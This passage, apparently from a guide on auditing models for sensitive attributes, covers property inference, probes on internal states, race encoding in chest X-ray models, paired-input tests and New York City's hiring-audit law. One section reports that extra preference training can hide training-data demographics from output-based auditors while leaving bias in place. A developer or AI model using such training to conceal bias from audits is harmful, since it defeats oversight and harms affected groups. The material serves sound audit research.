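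Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out that most differentially private methods are meant to keep overall statistics as accurate as possible while protecting individuals. This helps explain why differential privacy made no clear difference in the Texas hospital experiment on ethnicity.

A random string such as a hash has no connection with anyone's health or ethnicity, so a model can reproduce it only by memorizing it. A test based on such strings therefore measures memorization cleanly but can't detect learned correlations.

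### Property inference

Suri and Evans define property inference as a test between two candidate training distributions. For example, one might be 50% women and the other 80%. The developer picks one at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The auditor knows both candidates and has to work out from the model which one the developer used.

A simple method is to measure the model's accuracy on fresh samples from each candidate training distribution and choose the candidate where accuracy is higher. This requires only the model's outputs. Another method, which takes more computation, is to train hundreds of similar models, often called shadow models, on each candidate, then train another network to predict the candidate from a model's weights. Suri and Evans used 800 models per candidate.

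Accuracy alone is a poor measure of leakage, because telling 50% from 100% is much easier than telling 50% from 52%. Suri and Evans therefore convert it into a number of records. They calculate how many records the auditor would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well with the best possible statistical test:

*n* = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(*a*/*b*, (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*)))

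Here ω is the accuracy of the test, *a* is the smaller of the two candidate shares and *b* is the larger. At 95% accuracy, distinguishing a share of 50% from one of 100% is equivalent to seeing fewer than three records, while distinguishing 50% from 52% is equivalent to seeing about 42.

If the auditor estimates the share directly, the formula is simpler:

*n* = *a*(1 − *a*) / squared error

This is the usual formula for a survey's error, solved for the number of people surveyed. In this version, *a* is the true share.

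By this measure, most of the models that Suri and Evans tested leaked little. When the auditor had to choose between two possible shares of women in census data, the typical leakage was only 0.2 of a record, and the shares had to differ by about 50 percentage points for the auditor to be right 75% of the time. Estimating the share directly from the model's weights did better, at 8.8 records. If half the people are women, the typical error of such an estimate is about 17 percentage points.

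A model that estimated patients' ages from X-rays of their hands leaked much more. Direct estimates of the share of women in its training data were about as accurate as counting the women in a random sample of 269 records, with a typical error of about three percentage points. The training data had no column for sex, but bones mature earlier in girls than in boys, which may partly explain the leak.

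Property inference can be confounded too. Suri and Evans reproduced the accuracy reported in earlier experiments when they used the original setup. Accuracy dropped significantly when they ensured that the auditor and the developer shared no records and that all training sets were the same size. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from differences other than the property in question.

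### Correlations carry the leak

*Dataset-Level Attribute Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) tested whether removing the sensitive column prevents property inference. In the main experiments, two organizations trained a model together without showing each other their data. One of them then used only the model's outputs to decide whether a sensitive value made up 33% or 67% of the other's records.

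Depending on the dataset, the guesses about the make-up of the training data were right 61% to 98% of the time when the model had trained on the sensitive column, and 59% to 96% of the time when it hadn't. In hospital records, removing the gender column lowered accuracy only from 73% to 69%. But when Zhang and colleagues added an artificial attribute with no connection to the rest of the data, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as chance. Information about the missing column had leaked through the columns that correlated with it.

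This is why an auditor can find out more about learned correlations from property inference than from membership inference. But knowing that 60% of a hospital's patients were women doesn't show whether the model can infer that a particular patient is a woman. To test for a correlation directly, an auditor could use two candidate datasets with equal shares of ill people, but with illness linked to the habit in only one of them. Suri and Evans's definition allows this, although their own experiments dealt with shares and the structure of networks.

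*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the privacy of individuals from the confidentiality of a dataset, and breaching each can cause a different harm. Because of the stigma, a hospital may want to hide that many of its patients have HIV, even if nobody could identify a single patient.

### Property inference on language models

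Huang and colleagues tested property inference on language models they had fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. For some tests, they built training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women, then tried to recover that percentage from the models.

The study's simplest successful method needs only the model's outputs. The test used three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", generated 2,000 continuations of each, and counted how many of the invented patients were women. The other method also trains shadow models on data with known shares of women, to learn how the frequency of words such as "her" and "ovaries" changes with that share.

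The results depended heavily on whether the model had been trained to predict the whole conversation or only the doctor's answer. The table gives the average error for Meta's Llama 3, in percentage points.

| Method | Trained on the whole conversation | Trained on the answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Asking the model for the share | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Counting women in generated text | 1.1 | 14.5 |
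| Word frequencies and shadow models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

Asking the model directly was hardly better than always guessing 50%. Counting worked extremely well for the models trained on whole conversations but failed for the others. Clues to a patient's sex are mostly in the patient's own message, which those other models never learned to write. When they invented a patient, they probably relied on what they had learned before fine-tuning. The original Llama 3 made about 63% of its patients women.

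In a second set of tests, Huang and colleagues estimated the share of conversations that concerned certain conditions. For Llama 3 trained on whole conversations, the error was 0.6 points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data), 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 points for childbirth (10.6%). Before fine-tuning, the model had written about childbirth in only 0.3% of its conversations, and the researchers suspect that safety training had discouraged it from discussing the subject. If so, a model's earlier training can distort estimates of its later training data that are based on its outputs.

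### When further training changes the outputs

A year later, the same researchers showed that a developer can produce this effect on purpose. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), they took models already fine-tuned on the medical conversations and, without changing that data, trained them a little more to invent male and female patients in equal numbers. They used DPO and GRPO, two common methods for teaching a model to prefer some outputs over others.

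For a version of Llama trained on whole conversations, estimating the share of women in the training data by counting women in the generated text had an average error of 3.5 percentage points. The extra training raised that error to 17.4 points with DPO and 13.6 with GRPO, so always guessing 50% would have been at least as accurate. The quality of the model's medical answers hardly changed, so testing its ordinary performance would not reveal the problem.

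The word-frequency method still partly worked. Its error rose from 3.3 points to 6.9 with DPO and 8.2 with GRPO, but always guessing 50% gives an error of roughly 13 points. The extra training had changed how often the model wrote about women, but it hadn't removed every link between individual words and the original data. Counting also recovered some of the signal when the prompts used openings that the developer hadn't used in the extra training, with errors of 11.7 points for DPO and 7.6 for GRPO.

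Huang and colleagues present this as a way to protect confidential data, but they acknowledge it could also hide demographic bias in the training data. An auditor who sees only outputs might be unable to tell a model trained on equal numbers of men and women from one trained mostly on men and then taught to write about both equally. The second model could still give worse answers to women, because the extra training rewarded it only for the patients it invented.

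The extra training in this study targeted the exact property the researchers were testing for, so the study doesn't show that ordinary safety training hides such properties to the same extent. But most commercial chatbots go through training of this general kind, and an outside auditor rarely knows what it rewarded. If property inference fails on such a model, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive. A copy of the model from before the final stage of training would help, or enough detail about that stage to put the shadow models through it too.

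## Reading a sensitive attribute from a model's internal states

Further training can change what a chatbot writes about people without removing everything it learned about them, so an auditor with white-box access should also examine the model's internal states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from those states. Probes take little compute to train and often score well, but a high score can result from what the probe itself learned or from clues in the text, with little contribution from the model under audit.

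### Building a probe

The best-known probes for user attributes come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, and they worked with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. An auditor would follow the same steps:

1. Collect conversations from people whose attribute is known. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 write 13,900 conversations in which one side played, for example, a male user. The instruction to the model supplied the label. As a check, GPT-4 read the conversations and guessed the attribute, and it agreed with the label for 88% of them on age, 93% on gender and 95% on socioeconomic status.
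2. Run each conversation through the model and save its internal states. At each layer, this model produces 5,120 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers saved the numbers for one token per conversation.
3. Train the probe. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 5,120 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Each probe separated one category from the others, such as adolescents from all other ages, and each layer had its own probes.
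4. Test the probe on examples held back from training. At the best layer, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for status.

Chen and colleagues picked the best layer using the same held-back conversations they used to report accuracy, which favors layers that happened to do well on those conversations. An auditor should choose the layer using one set of people and measure its accuracy on another.

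The auditor should also split the data by person rather than by conversation, as Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) did in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. One of their datasets, PRISM, has 8,011 real conversations from 1,500 people. Splitting the conversations at random would put most of these people in both the training and the test data, and the probe could then use a person's writing style to match them to their label from training.

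### Choosing the layer, the token and the classifier

The best layer to probe on familiar data may not be the best on new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Correctness isn't a user attribute, but the design choices are the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, middle-layer probes scored 0.58 on familiar data and last-layer probes scored 0.52. When the researchers trained the probes on a different kind of task, the middle-layer probes still scored 0.25, while the last-layer probes fell to −0.05. A middle layer is therefore a sensible starting point, though the auditor should test every layer.

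The choice of token affects what the probe measures. Chen and colleagues added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and read the model's internal states at the last token. This makes gender easier to read, because the next word would name it, but it may also prompt an inference the model wouldn't otherwise make. When they read the last token of the user's own message instead, accuracy was only two or three points lower. That position is better suited to auditing what the model infers without such a prompt.

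Stacey and colleagues got the best results on new data by averaging the internal states over all the tokens of the model's response. But the clues to a user's age or religion are mostly in the user's messages, so an auditor should compare several token positions on held-out data before choosing one.

The usual first choice of classifier is a linear probe, such as logistic regression, because a more powerful classifier is more likely to learn the task by itself.

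### When the probe learns the task itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to test whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in a model's internal states or the probe's own memorization. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict whether each word in a sentence was a noun, a verb or another part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these random labels, so the probe has to memorize which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task "selectivity".

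| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but far better at memorizing random labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the network to ten hidden units limited its capacity with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences and penalizing large weights also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the numbers during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but didn't work reliably.

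*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes assigning a random label to each distinct word and applying that label wherever the word appears. An auditor of user attributes could do the same with people, giving each participant a random label and applying it to all of that person's conversations. If a probe trained on some of the conversations could predict the labels of the rest, it would be recognizing individuals, and a gender probe's score on the same split would be inflated.

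Some researchers use a simpler check and shuffle the labels completely. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes that sorted internal states into three classes had accuracies of 69% to 91% on 13 models. After shuffling, average accuracy dropped to 33%, which is chance. The drop confirms that the score depends on the real labels, but shuffling is a much weaker test than a control task, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples. Even a probe powerful enough to learn the real task on its own would fail on them.

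Selectivity can mislead too. It relies on the assumption that the internal states contain nothing useful for the control task, but they do identify the word, more clearly in some layers than in others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption because its own probing method ranked last on selectivity, while its other experiments contradicted that ranking. Selectivity is good for spotting a probe with far too much capacity, but small differences in selectivity shouldn't decide which probe to use.

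### When an untrained network scores well too

A network with random weights still retains information about its input. Similar sentences produce similar internal states, and a probe can use this similarity. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for interpretable features on trained and untrained versions of three language models. The trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the untrained versions 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

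*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show it responding to human emotions.) The auditor replaces the model's weights with random ones, trains the same probe on the result, and repeats this *B* times. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

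With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. If three of them match the real model, the p-value is 4/101, or about 4%.

The paper applied this test to BERT, an early language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same probes on 100 randomized networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. For the other layers, the test shows only that training hadn't made parts of speech measurably easier to read. Those layers may still contain the information, because the words themselves reveal much of it.

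### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Comparing a model with a random network shows what training added, but a classifier that works directly on the text may do better than either. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg therefore proposes judging every probe score against two reference points. The floor is how well a few simple inputs, chosen in advance, predict the attribute without the model. The ceiling is the best prediction anyone could make from the full input. The model computes its internal states from that input, so no probe can beat the ceiling. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the result to report is the share of it that the probe recovers:

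share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical attribute, such as age in years, the scores are values of *R*², the share of the variation that a prediction explains. If *T* is the attribute, *O* the simple inputs and *I* the full input, then

floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

Here Var(*T* | *O*) is the variance in age among people with the same simple inputs, and E is the average over everyone. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of *R*².

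Chen and colleagues' gender probe scored 0.94. The wording of the full conversations, including the chatbot's replies, gives a floor of 0.92, and Garg sets the ceiling at 1. The probe therefore recovered (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or a quarter, of the gap between floor and ceiling. The 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the share could be anything from 45% to zero.

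The same method can also support a claim. An earlier study had reported that a probe could predict a named place's location from Llama-2's internal states, with an *R*² of 0.91 for the largest model. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone gives an *R*² of 0.61. The probe therefore explained 0.30 of the 0.39 that spelling left unexplained, or 77%, which is good evidence that the model supplied knowledge that wasn't in the spelling.

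The floor serves the same purpose for a probe as the imputation baseline does for a model's outputs, so the auditor should again try several classifiers and keep the best. The ceiling is often unknown, and setting it to 1 is cautious because that can only reduce a positive result. When the floor is close to the ceiling, a tiny error changes the share greatly, so it is better to compare the raw scores.

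The auditor should also choose the simple inputs before seeing any probe scores. If there is no obvious choice, Garg recommends reporting several floors, each using more information than the last. For a chatbot, one floor might use only the topic of the conversation, and the next might add the words the user chose.

### What the role-played conversations can show

Garg calculated the floor for Chen and colleagues' conversations by training classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. This table's middle column gives results for the main probes, which read the internal states after the added words about the user. The last column gives results for probes that read them at the end of the user's message.

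| Attribute | Floor from wording (95% interval) | Probe after added words | Probe at end of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All four main probes score within the floor's interval, and all four probes at the end of the message score below the floor. Chen and colleagues noted that accuracy generally rose from layer to layer. This may only mean that later layers arrange the same information in a way that is easier for a linear probe to read. They took the rise as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, but a word count does just as well without using any layers.

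Some of the clues reflected GPT-3.5 more than the people it was imitating. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2's, its accuracy on gender was only 0.76. Probes trained on writing by real people can have similar problems. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained probes to judge how well people write in a language they are learning, and found that the probes tended to rely on the topic and on which language the text was in.

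Garg says this doesn't rule out that Llama-2 has an internal estimate of its users. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 wrote the conversations to display the attribute, so the wording was bound to reveal it and leave little room for improvement. Testing for an internal estimate would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked the chatbot about clothes, travel and exercise. After six turns, the probes were right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Always answering "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 had a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 65 and 11 were women.

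One man in the trial kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the probe showed that the model had classified him as a woman. An accuracy score based on users' actual gender counts this result as an error, even though the probe seems to have correctly detected the model's inference.

### Real conversations are much harder

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested the same kind of inference on real conversations from people who had stated their own attributes. They first gave PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, and asked it to pick an answer for each attribute. The table shows the percentage it got right.

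| Attribute | Always giving the most common answer | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 52.8 | 50.5 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 70.4 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.0 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 68.4 |
| Religion | 59.9 | 58.8 |

Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of the seven attributes. It guessed typical answers such as "male" and "native speaker" too often. The researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save computation, so these scores may understate what it can do.

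Linear probes trained on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, generally beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer in some of the later layers, but their scores were low. The best probes scored about 70 with only two groups of equal size, where guessing scores about 50, and about 40 with all the groups included.

The probes did better against their baselines than Kimi did against its own, partly because the probes' baselines were easier to beat. The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which gives every group equal weight regardless of size. Suppose 60% of people belong to the largest of three groups. Always naming that group is right 60% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 25 out of 100 because it scores zero on the other two groups. A probe could easily beat 25 and still be right less than 60% of the time.

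Neither baseline uses the text, so the probes may also have learned little more than the topic. In PRISM, women were more likely than men to ask about recipes, younger people asked more about job searches, and older people more about elections. A baseline that uses only the topic would show how much of the result topic explains.

Probes trained on artificial clues may not work on real conversations at all. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) added to ordinary requests a sentence that revealed something about the user, and trained probes on three models' internal states. The probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar examples, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on them.

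Some of that difference may come from the labels. For the natural conversations, nobody knew the users' real attributes, so Holmov and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user and treated its answers as correct. A probe trained on those answers had an advantage when tested on more of them. The scores are also averages over 13 attributes, most of which, such as mood or trust in AI, are not legally protected.

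Still, using the model's own answers as labels is reasonable if the auditor is clear about what the probe measures. A probe trained on people's real attributes shows how much private information someone could extract from the internal states. Training it on the model's answers instead shows what the model has inferred about a user, correctly or not, which is probably more useful for explaining why a man gets suggestions for dresses.

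### What a low score can miss

A low score may mean that the model's internal states don't encode the attribute, or that the auditor looked for it in the wrong way. The simplest mistake is to read the wrong layer. Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes beat their baselines only in some of the later layers, so an auditor who had saved activations from only an early layer would have found nothing.

A linear probe can also miss an attribute that depends on a combination of numbers inside the model. In the earlier illness example, two features reveal the illness only together. If two of the model's internal numbers encode an attribute in the same way, a logistic regression does no better than chance, because it can only add them up.

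A network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello shows how a probe can miss information that a model holds. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs from one color to the other. Garg trained linear probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty, and they were right 74% of the time. A classifier that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all the flips was right 80% of the time, so an auditor relying on these probes would wrongly conclude that the network didn't keep track of the flips. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, and a linear probe reached 99% when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move.

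The model had encoded the information all along, but as a different feature from the one the probe was trained to detect. The same could easily happen with information about people. A hiring model might encode whether a candidate is older than usual for the job, and a probe for age in years could largely miss it.

Restricting a probe to avoid misleadingly high scores can make misleadingly low ones more likely. If an attribute is spread thinly over thousands of neurons, a linear probe that uses all of them can still find it, but a search limited to a few may not. A strict limit on a probe's capacity also prevents it from detecting many nonlinear patterns. The auditor should therefore run both a simple probe and a more powerful one, and report the control-task results for each.

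Too few labels cause a similar problem. With 5,120 numbers per person and only 300 people, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the probe has found the real pattern. To check whether there are enough labels, the auditor can train the probe on a quarter of the people, then half, then all of them. If the score is still rising, more labels would probably raise it further, and the auditor should report it as a minimum.

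A probe can also fail on new data even when the model still encodes the information. Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset often did badly on another, but new probes trained on the second dataset could do well. An auditor whose probe works on invented conversations but fails on real ones should retrain it on the real ones before concluding that the model doesn't encode the attribute.

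Finally, the input may contain too little evidence. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserved. A new kind of data contained less information, which lowered the ceiling on the probe's score from 0.82 to 0.47. The score itself fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score doesn't show that the networks had stopped representing the total weight.

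A single conversation may also limit how accurately a probe can read an attribute, since Zaman and Garimella's model typically needed most of a person's ChatGPT history to consistently predict the right age bracket. If a chatbot remembers a year of messages, an auditor should run the probe on a year of messages too.

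## Testing whether a model uses an inference, and whether it can be removed

A probe can show that a model's internal states contain information about a person's ethnicity, but the model may never use it. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to compare the model's decisions, or remove the attribute and see what changes. Chest X-rays are a good test case because models that diagnose disease from them also contain information about the patient's race.

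### Race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally consider impossible. On chest X-rays from a dataset not used for training, the networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 (random guessing gives 0.5).

The networks could have been using something simpler, such as body weight or a disease that is more common in one group, so the researchers tried to predict race from those facts alone. They also removed possible clues from the images.

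| Basis for predicting race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-rays without the bone-density information | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-rays with no disease found | 0.94 |

None of the simpler explanations came close to accounting for how well race could be predicted. Race was still predictable after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, a ninth of the image was enough. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the labels alone suggest.

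Earlier studies had found that diagnostic models were more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if the patients were Black or female. Gichoya and colleagues combined this with their finding that models can recognize race, and concluded that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". But they didn't measure whether any diagnosis depended on race, so the link between recognizing race and making more errors was still a hypothesis. They also acknowledged that their study established no new disparities.

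### Why a model may ignore what a probe can read

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested that hypothesis in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They argue that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses race. It is necessary because if a model's diagnoses varied with race, they would be a clue to race, so a good enough probe would succeed.

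To explain why it isn't sufficient, they imagine a network that sorts objects by color, and ask whether it also uses their shape. The two tasks can relate in three ways:

- They may use separate features. If color depends on one number and shape on another, a probe that sees only the number for color can't read the shape.
- They may use the same features in different combinations. Suppose the sum of two internal numbers gives the color and their difference gives the shape. A probe can read the shape perfectly, but the network sorts by the sum, which contains no information about shape.
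- They may have nearly the same answer. If almost all blue objects are round, a network that has worked out the color has largely worked out the shape too.

A probe for shape succeeds even if the tasks share only their features, but shape is likely to affect the sorting only if they also share their answers.

Glocker and colleagues showed how little a successful probe proves by running the same race probe on four networks. One had been trained only on everyday photographs, not X-rays, and another had random weights. The table shows the AUC for telling each racial group from the other two.

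| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs can't have learned to recognize race in X-rays, yet the probe predicted race as well from its features as from the disease model's. An auditor who saw only the first row could easily conclude that the disease model had learned about race while learning to diagnose.

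The researchers also trained a network to predict race, sex and disease together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher, but it was no better at detecting disease. Race and disease varied in largely different directions in its internal states, as they would if the tasks shared features but not answers. In the ordinary disease model, the researchers saw no obvious pattern by race or sex, although younger patients clustered with the healthy ones.

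This is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't use race heavily, but it may still use race to some extent. Statistical tests found some differences in the model's outputs between racial groups, and the researchers warn that looking at plots can miss weak connections.

### Matching the patients

Glocker and colleagues then asked whether the error gaps came from the model or from the patients used to test it. Black patients in the data were younger on average, for example, and had different rates of disease. From two public collections of X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, they drew new test sets with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and rates of disease across groups, then measured the errors again.

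| Measure | Data | Black patients | White patients | Black, after matching | White, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans labeled "no finding" | CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Abnormal scans labeled "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Fluid around the lungs correctly detected | CheXpert | 71% | 77% | 72% | 78% |
| Fluid around the lungs correctly detected | MIMIC-CXR | 79% | 84% | 80% | 85% |

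Matching removed nearly all of the gap in "no finding" errors, so most of that gap probably came from the make-up of the test sets. But the model still missed more cases of fluid around the lungs in Black patients. The study doesn't establish why. If doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, the labels would be wrong, and matching can't correct for that.

Matching helps to explain a gap but doesn't make it harmless. The real patients in the first dataset were not matched, and the model still labeled more of the abnormal scans from Black patients as healthy.

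The best evidence on the other side is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different tasks, settings and training methods. The more accurately a probe could read an attribute from a model, the larger the model's error gap tended to be, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute they highlight. Training methods that suppressed the attribute also narrowed the gaps on data from the same hospital, with little loss of accuracy.

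This makes it harder to dismiss encoding as irrelevant. But a correlation across models doesn't prove that the attribute caused the errors, because a training setting could increase both encoding and errors. The improvements also didn't transfer reliably. In five of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

### Comparing decisions between groups

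The simplest test an auditor can run without access to a model's internals is to compare its selection rates across groups. If a hiring model invites 30% of women and 40% of men to interview, the ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the model uses sex. Suppose a job requires a license that 60% of the men and 30% of the women have, and the model invites 80% of license holders and 10% of everyone else, regardless of sex. It will invite 52% of the men and 31% of the women, a ratio of only 0.60.

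Comparing error rates separately for qualified and unqualified people avoids this problem and can also reveal discrimination that selection rates miss. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. The model invites 40 qualified men, but for the women it invites 20 who are qualified and 20 who aren't. The selection rates are equal, giving a ratio of 1, yet the model has rejected 60% of the qualified women and 20% of the qualified men.

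But error rates depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a decision. If one group's scores are slightly higher overall, that group will get more false alarms, even if the model is equally good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in every group. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern among 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of two hospitals, no model was statistically significantly better at ranking patients of one race than another. But false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical difference between the groups with the most and fewest false alarms was 12 per 100 healthy scans at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

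The same pattern appeared when the classifiers used features from a network with random weights, so it doesn't depend on what the network learned in training. The classifiers themselves could still have picked up race. If the problem is the threshold, a hospital may be able to correct it without retraining the model. The ranking result is limited because the typical test at the first hospital could only detect differences in AUC above about 0.08, and so could have missed smaller ones.

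A model may make more errors on some groups because their images are harder to read, so it helps to compare its error gaps between groups with those of human experts. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* did this for a chest X-ray model and found that the model's gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

A model can also use an attribute while every overall average stays equal. Suppose 100 women and 100 men, all equally qualified, apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for an office job. The model invites 30 women and 50 men to interview for the warehouse job, and 50 women and 30 men for the office job. Overall, it invites 80 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men, so the selection rates and error rates match. Calculating the rates separately for each job would reveal the discrimination, but an auditor may not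 think to do it.

### Changing one cue

An auditor can detect this kind of use directly with paired inputs, such as two copies of an application that differ only in the name. In the example above, replacing a woman's name with a man's would help the applicant at the warehouse and hurt them at the office. These effects cancel out on average, so the auditor should also report how often the decision changes in either direction. With a language model, the auditor should also submit identical pairs to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

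A new name can suggest a different age or social class as well as a different sex, so a changed decision may have more than one explanation. Even if the decision stays the same, the model may still be using sex, because it could infer it from another cue, such as a women's college on the résumé, and largely ignore the new name. Replacing every cue would solve this, but it could also change the applicant's qualifications. For X-rays, where the information about race seems to be spread across the whole image, nobody knows which cue to change.

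A paired test also measures the effect of a cue without showing whether the model inferred anything from it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT opinions on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programs that matched those of a typical Republican or Democratic voter, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers to the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and answers to the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. ChatGPT may have inferred each user's party, or it may have responded only to the opinions themselves. The answers would also have varied somewhat between runs with identical opinions.

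### Audits under New York City's hiring law

New York City requires one of these tests for some employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The audit must report selection ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, compare error rates or use paired inputs. The law doesn't set a ratio at which an employer must stop using the tool.

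Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and an employer with a poor ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't. A missing report therefore doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

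Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The published ratios therefore come from a small, largely self-selected group and can't show how hiring tools treat applicants in general.

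### Removing an attribute from internal states

With white-box access, an auditor can test whether a model uses a sensitive attribute by removing it from the model's internal representations, a method called concept erasure. If the model's decisions change, it was probably using the attribute or something closely tied to it. Developers can also use erasure as a remedy by leaving it in place when they deploy the model.

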